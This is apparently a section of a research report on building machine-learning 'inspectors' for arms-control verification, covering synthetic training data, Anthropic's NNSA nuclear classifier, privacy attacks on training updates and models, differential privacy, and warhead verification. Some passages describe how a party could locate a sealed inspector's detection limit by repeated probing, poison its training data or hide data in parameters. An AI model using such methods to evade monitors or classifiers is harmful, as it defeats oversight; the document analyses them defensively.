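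It is hard to predict which details will matter. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, in *But it Looks so Real!* (2022), describe an experiment at Sandia with synthetic images of remote manipulator arms. They chose the background of each image at random, so it held no information about whether an arm was present. When they kept the same arms but replaced the panoramic background photographs with ordinary photographs of industrial sites, the models did worse on real photographs. Models trained with blank or noisy backgrounds did worse still.

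Even a perfectly realistic generator can produce only the kinds of violation its designers imagined. Hofmeijer and colleagues think that some real variation is impossible to anticipate, so the gap between synthetic and real data may never close completely. Real examples can include violations that nobody thought of, but they are only a partial remedy. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector learned from real recordings and still did worse on an unfamiliar disguise.

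### Sandia's uranium containers

Gastelum and colleagues wanted to find out whether models could learn to recognise nuclear equipment from synthetic images alone. They built Limbo, a public collection of one million computer-generated images of the steel cylinders that hold uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that enrichment plants process. They chose the cylinders partly because these are unclassified and common enough for the team to find real photographs for testing.

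The team modelled the containers from published specifications, gave them varying amounts of rust and scratches, and placed them in panoramic photographs or in a virtual oil refinery. A program randomised the positions, lighting and camera angle.

For one experiment, they trained sets of ten image classifiers on synthetic pictures of single 30-inch containers and tested them on real photographs. They reported two measures:

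$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{all alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{containers found}}{\text{all containers}}.$$

Recall is the share of containers that the model detects, so a recall of 0.5 means the model misses half of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends partly on how common the containers are in the test, because a model that sees more harmless pictures has more chances to raise a false alarm.

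The first set of models learned from pictures with a container and pictures of the background alone. The second set learned from pictures with a container and pictures of look-alike objects, such as propane tanks and beer kegs, instead of empty backgrounds. The last three columns give the results as numbers of pictures, for a test that includes 100 photographs of containers.

| Pictures without containers | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | False alarms |
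|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty backgrounds | about 0.28 | about 0.5 | 50 | 50 | about 129 |
| Look-alike objects | about 0.58 | about 0.35 | 35 | 65 | about 25 |

Models trained with only empty backgrounds as negative examples tended to classify any cylinder as a uranium container. Adding look-alikes removed most of the false alarms but also made models reject more of the real containers. An inspector with either set of results would be useless to A and B. The experiment suggests that examples of lawful work need as much thought as examples of violations, because the inspector learns little from lawful work that looks nothing like a violation.

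In a check on synthetic images, precision was over 87% and recall over 85%. Some of the difference between these figures and the real results may come from the container rather than the use of synthetic data. The check used 48-inch containers, and when the team later compared the two container types in real photographs, a different kind of model did better on the 48-inch ones.

After each round, the researchers studied the mistakes and changed the generator. Some models labelled people as containers, so the team added virtual people. The classifiers responded only to the first few containers in a row, so the team added rows of containers, which improved the results of models that also locate each object. This is a sensible way to improve a generator, but the team used the same real photographs to decide what to fix and to measure the outcome, so the test was not blind. A and B would struggle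 to copy this method, because somebody has to look at the real items the inspector got wrong.

Gastelum and colleagues noticed that people had no trouble with the synthetic containers and often mistook the pictures for real photographs. They concluded that the problem was mainly with the models, which rely on details that people ignore. Their 2023 poster, *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers*, reports that models trained to locate objects did better than the classifiers, but that models trained on synthetic data "still perform worse than they should".

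### Better results from more variety

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) got much better results in an industrial study, *SynthRender and I-AsSET*. They trained a model on 4,000 synthetic images and no real ones to find 32 kinds of parts, including screws, washers and pneumatic fittings. When tested on 508 real photographs containing almost 20,000 labelled parts, the model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 91.6%.

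They achieved this largely by varying the images. The biggest improvement came from letting simulated gravity drop the parts into place, so that they lay as real parts do. Varying the colour and brightness of the light also helped, as did covering the parts in random materials, which forced the model to rely on shape. Realistic materials that the researchers had chosen by hand worked less well, with recall of only 87.2%. The model trained on them had apparently learned how the simulator draws reflections, and it missed many more small steel balls in real photographs.

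These two versions both scored 99.3 out of 100 on new synthetic images, using a standard measure that combines precision and recall. On real photographs, they scored 95.1 and 92.5. The researchers could not have known from the synthetic test alone which version would do better on real photographs or how far either score would drop.

A little real data made a large difference:

| Real images added to the 4,000 synthetic ones | Score with random materials | Score with realistic materials |
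|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| 1 | 97.1 | 95.9 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

Most of the real photographs show every part once or twice, so a single one can hold up to 64 labelled examples. Five such photographs hold at most 320, compared with 4,000 synthetic images. When Sandia's researchers added a few real images in 2020, performance stayed about the same, but Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several later studies with substantial gains. They regard the reason as an open question. Models trained on synthetic images may recognise much the same simple features as models trained on real ones and differ mainly in how they combine them, which a few real examples could correct.

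If that also holds for data-centre records, A and B could combine two of the three answers. They could do most of the training on public simulations, then adjust the inspector on a small number of secret records, using secret sharing or a sealed system. This would need much less computation than training on secret data throughout.

The industrial test was easier than A and B's problem in some respects. Araya-Martinez and colleagues had exact designs of the parts, knew which camera they would use and set the simulated camera at realistic distances. They also picked their best version by its score on the real photographs, so those photographs were not a blind test either, though the method did well on two other collections. A and B might know about as much about a declared data centre with agreed sensors, but they would know much less about an undeclared one that B's intelligence service observes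 from a distance. Limbo's real photographs, which came from many public sources, are closer to the undeclared case.

Parts that differ only in size remained difficult. Shown one part at a time, the model named the right part in 88.5% of photographs overall, but in only 80.4% of those showing a part with a larger or smaller twin. In nearly all its errors, it mistook a part for its twin, usually choosing the larger one. A cap on training runs also depends on size, so A and B should test the inspector on lawful runs just below the cap as well as on obvious violations.

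Less familiar sensors can be much harder to simulate. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) concerns event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. Traffic detectors trained only on simulated event-camera data did poorly on real data, and they improved almost in proportion to the share of real data in their training. Simulated power-probe readings could have the same problem, because a simulator has to imitate the probe's noise and errors as well as the chip.

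Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found variety more useful than realism. This helps A and B, because they can simulate many model sizes, chip types and ways of dividing up the work without disclosing which ones A uses. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues likewise lost little accuracy by training on a wide range of circumstances. A generator fitted closely to A's own records might produce more realistic examples, but somebody could learn about the records by studying its output. Mantellassi warns of this risk for military datasets in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (2024) and points out that synthetic data is not automatically private.

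### Invented text

An inspector that reads code, logs or messages might be trained on text written by a language model. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared real and synthetic training texts on ten tasks. Real texts gave better results on all ten, although synthetic texts worked better when the language model was shown a few real ones first. The difference between real and synthetic texts was small when the right label was fairly clear and much larger when it was a matter of opinion. That gives A and B another reason to prefer rules about a message's subject to rules about its author's purpose.

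*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a more recent comparison covering languages with little training text, found a smaller gap for some generators. Classifiers trained on synthetic texts from the Gemma or Qwen models differed by at most 2% from those trained on human-written texts. The gap was larger in the paper's main results, so the choice of generator matters.

These comparisons used tasks where real texts were available, so they don't show how well a language model can imitate a state's secret messages. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists known differences between synthetic and human text, including stronger biases and different use of language. It also notes that models trained on synthetic data can progressively lose the ability to represent rare events. That would be a serious fault in an inspector, because violations are rare, especially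 carefully hidden ones.

### A nuclear classifier built from a shareable list

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects when someone may be using its AI model, Claude, to help develop nuclear weapons. The company built it with government laboratories and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA had classified information to protect, and Anthropic had its users' conversations.

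They worked around these secrets in several steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
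5. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

The NNSA disclosed its list, some example prompts and its opinion of the results, but withheld the classified knowledge behind them. Anthropic does not say what that knowledge covered. Anthropic, in turn, did not have to show the agency any real conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company generated more than 300 synthetic prompts to protect users' privacy. Anthropic describes using them only for testing, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that they were also used for training.

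The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If $h$ is the harmful share, the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

$$0.052\,h = 1 - 0.962 = 0.038, \qquad h \approx 0.73.$$

Real traffic has a very different mix of harmful and harmless conversations. Suppose ten conversations in a million are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be around 1%. The test could easily have missed a false-alarm rate that low, because only about 80 of its 300 prompts were harmless and the most likely result would have been no false alarms.

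The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The synthetic data evidently did not cover a sudden rise in public interest in the subject. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are difficult to reproduce in synthetic data.

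The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the first, but the testers were still inventing prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well in real use but doesn't give its rate of misses or false alarms. The miss rate would be especially hard to measure, because somebody would have to find the harmful conversations that the classifier had failed to flag.

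### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them and the classifier is unnecessary.

Her argument raises a related problem for A and B. A classifier built without secrets might flag an open request for a bomb design but pass a harmless-looking question about some material, because only a weapons designer would know why the answer matters. If the NNSA considered that connection too sensitive to share, it would have left it off the list. Anthropic's synthetic prompts would then probably not have covered it either, and such a miss would not have lowered the 94.8%.

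Anthropic's announcement came before Khlaaf's criticism but partly answers it. People who knew the secrets wrote the list, supplied examples and checked the labels. They could use their knowledge to choose signs that were safe to share, much as a doctor can teach a receptionist which symptoms are urgent without teaching them medicine. A classifier can often recognise what somebody is trying to do without having the answer they want.

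This works only for violations with signs that the experts can safely describe. The NNSA could measure how many violations it misses by writing classified prompts, running them through a copy of the classifier in its own secure laboratory and releasing only the percentage detected. The result would show whether the list had left out too much, and a high percentage would largely answer the problem of missing secrets. Anthropic did not mention such a test in its announcement.

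The NNSA and Anthropic also both wanted to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, so the NNSA had no reason to leave anything out. If A wrote a list of signs for detecting its own violations, however, it could omit the ones that would expose its plans. B could write the list instead, but then A would learn which signs B knows to look for.

### A blind trial for each rule

None of these results can tell A and B whether synthetic training will work for their own rule. Detecting a steel washer, a nuclear test and a hidden training run are different problems, and good results on one prove little about the others. For a given rule, they could settle the matter with a blind trial on real items that neither side's modellers had seen:

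1. A and B finish the inspector and publish a commitment to it, so that nobody can change it afterwards. They also agree on the miss and false-alarm rates that it must achieve.
2. A separate team collects real examples of violations and lawful activity. It devises some disguises of its own and tells the modellers nothing about them.
3. The inspector judges every item once.
4. The team reports misses and false alarms separately for each kind of violation, for lawful work that resembles a violation and for ordinary lawful work.
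5. If the inspector fails and the modellers change it, the team collects new items for the next trial.

The separate team matters because Sandia's researchers, like Araya-Martinez and colleagues, used their real photographs to guide their choices. A and B should also test the inspector on synthetic versions of the same kinds of item. The difference between its real and synthetic scores would measure the gap directly, without the change of container that complicates the Limbo figures.

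A first trial of a detector for training runs wouldn't need state secrets. A neutral laboratory could rent a group of AI chips, train openly available models, disguising some of the runs, and record the power use. Kimpson and colleagues' method, which they have tested only on generated traces, would be a good candidate. If it failed on undisguised training in a rented data centre, A and B would have little reason to trust it on a hidden run. If it passed, they would still need to test it on the kinds of chips and software that their secret sites use.

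Hardly anyone outside a few governments has real warheads or nuclear tests to measure. But a nuclear-armed state could privately test a published model on its own stored measurements to learn whether training on simulated data had prepared the model for real data.

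## How much the training updates and the finished model reveal

If synthetic examples fail such a trial, A and B will have to train the inspector partly on real records. The updates they exchange and the finished model both depend on those records, so a rival who studies either can learn something about them. A rival might learn:

- whether a particular record was among the examples
- what the record contains
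- a general property of the examples, such as how many sites they come from, or whether any come from a certain type of facility
- the inspector's detection limit, meaning how well somebody must hide a violation before the inspector misses it

Privacy researchers have mostly studied the first two, because their main aim is to protect individual people. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a general property is not a significant privacy risk because it reveals hardly anything about a specific person. The paper makes an exception for federated learning when one participant's data concern only one person or a few. A and B are an extreme case of this, because all of A's examples concern A. B may care little about one five-second power reading but a great deal about how many data centres A has. A could use the detection limit to cheat even if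 it learned nothing about B's records.

### Whether a record was in the training data

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced this kind of test. Models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones, and Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognise the difference.

The test works much less well on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest versions to models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained comparison models on more than 20 billion words and parts of words. Given one passage from the training data and one from elsewhere, the test would identify the training passage less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for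 guessing. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers have also overstated how well the same method works on other models. The method's precision drops substantially when developers take ordinary steps to prevent memorising and when few of the candidate records were in the training data. It remains useful for ranking records by how likely they are to have been in the training data.

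Between states, A can only run this test on records it already has, but those include the logs of all its own sites, even any it never declared. If the inspector is unusually confident about the log of one secret site, A has reason to suspect that B was watching it. The test is weaker because B's reading would come from a different sensor and wouldn't match A's log exactly. But a site that B watched for months may have supplied hundreds of readings, and the weak evidence from each adds up. A's counter-intelligence service doesn't need proof, since even a ranked list of sites to search for a spy would be useful.

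### Recovering records from updates

Shared gradients, the changes to a model's parameters computed from a group of examples in one step of training, can reveal those examples. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed this in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, where they recovered images accurate to the pixel and text that matched word for word. For years before that, many researchers had thought gradients were safe to share.

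Later work studied larger groups of examples, called batches. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. It examines the gradient from a single round of training a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random starting parameters. The table shows what share of a batch an observer recovered exactly, without interfering in the training.

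| Examples in the batch | Photographs (ImageNet) | Smartphone motion readings | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 100% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0% |

The motion readings are the most similar of these to power readings from a data centre. A passive observer can recover little from a large batch of them, but a dishonest coordinator can recover far more by altering the model before sending it out. Using one batch of similar data, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every motion reading from batches of 512.

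These results require the participant to send the gradient from a single step. In federated averaging, a participant normally takes several steps before sending anything. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave that case to future work, along with networks whose first layer is convolutional, as in many image models. *ARES* (2026) reports that a dishonest coordinator can accurately recover examples from large batches with convolutional networks too. Some other attacks wouldn't work on an inspector. The one in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) relies on a batch having far fewer examples than the model has classes, and an inspector has only two classes.

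Large batches may still not protect B. With only two participants, A can work out B's update by subtracting its own from the total. If B has 20 intelligence readings of violations and trains only on those, its batch is well within the range where recovery was nearly complete for photographs and motion readings. B could mix them with a thousand lawful records, but the method recovers unusual examples first, and a violation among lawful records is likely to be unusual. In one batch of 256 examples, the method recovered 61, mostly those least like the rest.

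### Recovering records from the finished model

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues recovered training images using only the parameters of a finished classifier. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to tell animals from vehicles, with a million passes through 500 small photographs. They recovered dozens of the photographs, slightly noisy but recognisable.

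"Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks" explains roughly why training photographs can be recovered from a finished model. The kind of training it studies pushes the parameters towards a weighted sum of contributions from certain training examples, which gives one equation for each parameter. The network has about 4.1 million parameters. The 500 training photographs contain 3,072 numbers each, or about 1.5 million in total, so there are more equations than unknowns.

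The same count of equations and unknowns is encouraging for the small classifier that A and B could train on top of a public model. Its 1,000 weights give 1,000 equations, too few to determine the 10 million unknowns in 10,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each.

Larger training sets also make training examples harder to recover. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended reconstruction to models trained on 5,000 images, but *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all such attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and simple models.

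How well training examples can be recovered also depends on the optimiser, the rule a training program uses to adjust the parameters. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, repeated the experiment with three optimisers and scored the 30 best recoveries on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.4 is recognisable. For animals and vehicles, the average was 0.55 with Muon, 0.23 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.14 with Adam, a widely used alternative. In a related experiment, cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 neurons to 100 reduced Muon's score from 0.61 to 0.18. A and B could therefore lower the risk by using Adam and a small network, though Habani and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

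Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, are more sceptical about the danger. They prove that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many false training sets can fit the same parameters, and some differ greatly from the real one. They also find that networks trained more thoroughly are less exposed, but Haim and colleagues recovered better images after longer training, so the effect of longer training is still unclear. The proof gives A and B only limited reassurance, because each has plenty of prior knowledge. B knows roughly what a power reading looks like and can compare a doubtful recovery with satellite pictures.

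A leak can also be deliberate. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) shows that compromised training software can hide exact training examples in a model's parameters. If A hands over parameters, it has to trust the software that produced them.

### General properties of the examples

According to the survey *SoK* (2025), the first attacks on general properties worked on older types of model, and Ganju and colleagues extended them to neural networks. A network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it does, which makes two networks hard to compare. *Lessons Learned* (2022) credits Ganju and colleagues (2018) with a method that ignores the order. Their method needed the model's parameters, but Suri and Evans later carried out attacks using only its answers. Suri and Evans's *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) also extended the parameter-based attacks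 from networks of two or three layers to those of up to eight.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, estimated the share of women among the patients in a model's training data using only text that the model wrote. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. When they trained the model to continue whole conversations, their estimates were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average, and about 500 pieces of text were enough for an error below 2 points. When they trained it to write only the doctor's replies, the same method was off by 6 to 24 points. A second method, which used similar data and comparison models, was off by 7 to 11 points.

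This leak occurred even with a large model and thousands of examples, so it doesn't share the main limits of reconstruction. It does depend on the model writing text that resembles its training data, so an inspector that answers only "violation" or "no violation" gives a rival much less to count.

*Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes earlier attacks that determine whether a property appears in the data at all, which may be enough for a rival even without a percentage. A or B could use such an attack to learn whether the other has a type of facility it never admitted to having.

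Huang and colleagues accept that no useful model can keep every property of its data confidential, but they hope the sensitive properties are usually unrelated to the task. Customers' incomes, for example, are unrelated to answering their questions. The number of A's sites would likewise be unrelated to the inspector's task, but the tempo of A's training runs may be both the secret and the sign of a violation.

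A could hide an unrelated property before training starts. Huang and colleagues suggest using only part of the data, chosen so that its proportions match something already public. For example, A could supply the same number of records for each type of site on an agreed list. That would conceal how many sites of each type A has, though it would mean discarding data. A could also add noise designed to hide one chosen property. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) reports that such noise reduced an attack's accuracy and kept the results much more useful than noise that protects whole groups of records. But A would have to know in advance which properties to hide.

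### The detection limit

A can use its own copy of the inspector to find the detection limit by testing disguised violations, without needing a clever attack.

If B supplied the violations, the recovered examples could also show A how weak a signal B's sensors can pick up. Haim and colleagues expected to recover only examples close to the boundary between the two classes, and that is what they found. With all three optimisers that Habani and colleagues tested, every recognisable recovery came from an example at or near the boundary. For an inspector, those examples are the violations it can barely detect and the lawful work it nearly reports. The violations closest to the boundary may include B's faintest intelligence readings. Haim's and Habani's networks were small, and most were trained on 500 images, so nobody yet knows how serious this leak would be for a large inspector.

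Keeping the inspector sealed makes the limit harder to find, but not impossible. If the verdict depends on one quantity, such as how much A slows its training to disguise it, A could test the middle of the range, then keep halving the part that contains the limit. Ten trials would locate the limit to within about a thousandth of the range. However, B also sees the verdicts, and A would have to explain each alarm. A could run small, permitted jobs that look increasingly like violations and describe the alarms as false. B should therefore be suspicious if A's false alarms cluster around one kind of job.

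### Protecting a plant instead of a record

Differential privacy can restrict the first two leaks. In its pure form, with $\delta = 0$, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that these factors multiply conveniently. If two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ differ in $k$ records, then

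$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Suppose each record has a strong guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As before, B starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that particular records are in the data. The table shows how sure the inspector could make B.

| Records that belong together | Combined $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | B's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
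| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | practically 100% |

A plant that contributed 500 records therefore has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 50$, which gives no meaningful protection. The real leak might be much smaller than this worst case, but A no longer has a mathematical reason to think so.

A could demand $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the whole plant, which requires $\varepsilon = 0.0002$ for each of the plant's 500 records. Suppose A contributes only those records and B contributes another 500. Vadhan points out that differential privacy stops being useful when the $\varepsilon$ for each record is smaller than one divided by the number of records, which here is 0.001. At $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, replacing all 1,000 records with random numbers can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{1000 \times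 0.0002}$, or 1.22. If the real records produce a good inspector 90% of the time, random numbers must produce one at least 74% of the time, so the real records would have contributed very little.

The difficulty comes from having only two parties. With 100,000 phone users, the noise can hide everything one person typed, because the others supply the same general patterns. When A and B are the only participants, each supplies about half of what the inspector is meant to learn, so hiding either one's whole contribution means losing that half.

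A privacy guarantee for each record also leaves general facts exposed, such as the tempo that all of A's training runs share. Adding enough noise to hide such a fact would also stop the inspector from using it. A and B can avoid this conflict only if the fact is harmless or nobody can read the model that contains it.

### Accuracy lost to noise

Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, was the largest openly available language model trained from the beginning with differential privacy, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of text, with a very small $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, that would limit a rival's certainty about one sequence to 88%. The guarantee applies to each sequence, not each contributor, so 25 sequences from the same source would again have a combined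 $\varepsilon$ of 50.

Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* reports that, by Google's comparison, VaultGemma was about as useful as models without differential privacy from roughly five years earlier. Google's *VaultGemma 1B* page lists scores of 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options, and 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise made training less stable and required much larger batches and more computation.

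VaultGemma had a vast amount of text to learn from, while A and B have few violations. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) gives a rule that shows how much this matters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a private method can achieve an error of roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of features whose averages the method estimates. For 10,000 lawful records with 1,000 features each, this gives about 0.003. For 20 recordings of a violation, it gives 1.6. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, an error of 1.6 is larger than the whole range. The rule leaves out constant factors, but they would hardly rescue the second case. The paper also explains that the trade-off has a hard limit. For some tasks, researchers have proved that any method above a certain accuracy allows somebody to detect which records it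 used, so no differentially private method can be that accurate.

### Handing over the parameters or only the answers

A and B can each take a copy of the finished inspector, or they can keep it sealed and receive only its verdicts. The choice affects all four leaks.

| What a rival wants to learn | With the parameters | With only "violation" or "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was used | Can measure exactly how confident the inspector is | Sees the verdict but not the confidence |
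| What a record contains | Can sometimes recover examples from small networks | Can't use methods that need the parameters |
| A general property | Can examine the parameters for traces of it | Needs many answers, and each contains little information |
| The detection limit | Can try any number of disguises in private | Has to try them in real inspections, where the other side sees the alarms |

Sealing is clearly better for secrecy. It also protects general facts in a way that noise can't, because the inspector can use the tempo of A's training runs without B being able to read it. But many answers together can still reveal secrets. Vadhan notes that an analyst with enough approximate statistics about a dataset can reconstruct nearly all of it, so A and B would need to limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

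The updates need the same protection as the finished model. If A has already received B's update in every round, sealing the inspector at the end does not protect whatever those updates revealed.

Sealing also prevents both sides from testing the inspector at home. One compromise would be to split it into a large model trained only on public and synthetic data and a small classifier trained on secret records. A and B could each keep a copy of the large model and test it as much as they liked, while the classifier stayed sealed. Both sides could then examine the part containing most of the possible hidden faults, and most of the secrets would remain in the sealed classifier. A could still practise disguising violations against the large model, but it wouldn't know how the classifier would judge the same disguise.

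### When a leak is tolerable

Some leakage is unavoidable, so A and B need to decide how much they can accept. They should measure it against what a rival would know anyway. Huang and colleagues did this for the share of patients with mental disorders, which was 5.1% in a larger set of conversations. Before Llama 3 was trained on any of them, the text it generated gave an estimate of 1.65%, an error of about 3.5 points. After training, the error fell to 0.6 points, and the size of that drop is a measure of how much the training data revealed.

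A could measure its own risk without involving B:

1. A trains 100 versions of the inspector at home. For each one, a coin toss decides whether to include records from a secret site or replace them with ordinary records.
2. A gives its own specialists exactly what B would receive: the parameters, the updates or only the verdicts.
3. The specialists say which versions included the site.

If the guesses are right 50 times out of 100, A can be 95% confident that less than 60% would be right in the long run. B could run the same test on its intelligence readings. The two sides needn't set the same standard. A might accept B becoming slightly surer which chips A uses, while B might accept giving away almost nothing about a spy's position.

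The result of such a test depends on how skilled the specialists are. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made simple changes to attacks that recover faces from image models, and found leaks 1.16 to 6.59 times as high as standard tests had shown. The increases were biggest for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. They also found that leakage closely tracked resistance to manipulated inputs, with more resistant models leaking more. This is awkward for A and B, who want an inspector that the host can't fool. VaultGemma's tests, which detected no memorised text, may also have been too easy. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, think those tests probably missed the sequences that the model was most likely to have memorised.

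A rival can also keep the updates it receives and wait for better methods. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that the best earlier attack by a passive observer recovered batches of at most about 65 examples from a network as wide as theirs. Their own attack recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs. An update that looked safe under the old method might not be safe under the new one, and A can't retrieve it once it's sent. A failed attack is therefore reasonable evidence that a secret is safe if the secret will be out of date in a year. For longer-lived secrets, such as the location of a secret site or the identity of a source, the parties should want a limit that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, such as a sealed inspector that can release only a fixed number of yes-or-no answers.

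## Whether either side can trust examples the other supplied

A sealed inspector keeps A's records away from B, but it also keeps B from finding out whether the records are genuine. Each party supplies examples about itself to a model that will later judge it, so each has a reason to cheat. A could do this in three ways:

- supply a false item as genuine, such as a recording of some harmless job with the label "training run above the cap"
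- supply only genuine items, but leave out the kind of violation it plans to commit
- poison the training data, by choosing examples that make the finished inspector fail in a way that suits A

Secrecy makes false examples, gaps and poisoning harder to catch. People usually expose a false record by examining it, asking where it came from or showing it to a specialist, but B can't do any of that with a record it isn't allowed to see. B also can't notice a gap in a collection without knowing what the collection contains, or search hidden examples for signs of poisoning.

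The inspecting party can cheat too. B could take a recording of A's lawful work, present it as intelligence showing a violation, and refuse to say where it came from, claiming that the answer would expose a spy.

### The golden warhead

Nuclear inspectors call the reference item against which others are compared the "golden warhead." Templates and zero-knowledge comparisons show only that two objects match. R&D World's report on CONFIDANTE explains that the two sides must first agree on one authentic warhead, and every object that matches it is then accepted as authentic. If the reference were fake, every copy of it would pass and real warheads would fail.

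Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, call confirming that the reference warhead is genuine the most fundamental challenge of the template approach. Better instruments don't solve this problem. Glaser and colleagues designed a punched card whose published fingerprint stops the host from altering the template, but the card becomes valid only after a trusted warhead has passed a comparison with it.

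The usual remedy is to let the inspectors choose the reference from weapons in service. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors visit a random launch site unannounced and pick a warhead at random from an active missile. They can expect it to be real, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), because a state's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still relies on this reasoning.

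### Drawing warheads at random

In *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information*, Fetter and Cochran (1991) describe a procedure in which the host lists every site that holds warheads of a given type. Inspectors visit several sites at short notice, choose about ten warheads and put them in sealed, tagged containers. At the dismantling plant, a device measures the gamma rays from these warheads. It later compares other warheads with them and gives only a yes-or-no result.

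Suppose the host has 100 deployed warheads, 20 of them fakes, and the inspectors draw five. The chance that all five are genuine is

$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{79}{99} \times \frac{78}{98} \times \frac{77}{97} \times \frac{76}{96} \approx 0.32,$$

so the chance of drawing at least one fake is about 68%. With ten draws it rises to about 90%.

A fake may look just like a real warhead from outside, so the device compares the five objects with one another. Genuine warheads match each other, and a fake doesn't match them. The inspectors might not know which object is fake, but they would know that the five aren't all the same. The host would escape detection only if all five were fakes of the same kind, which would happen about once in 5,000 draws.

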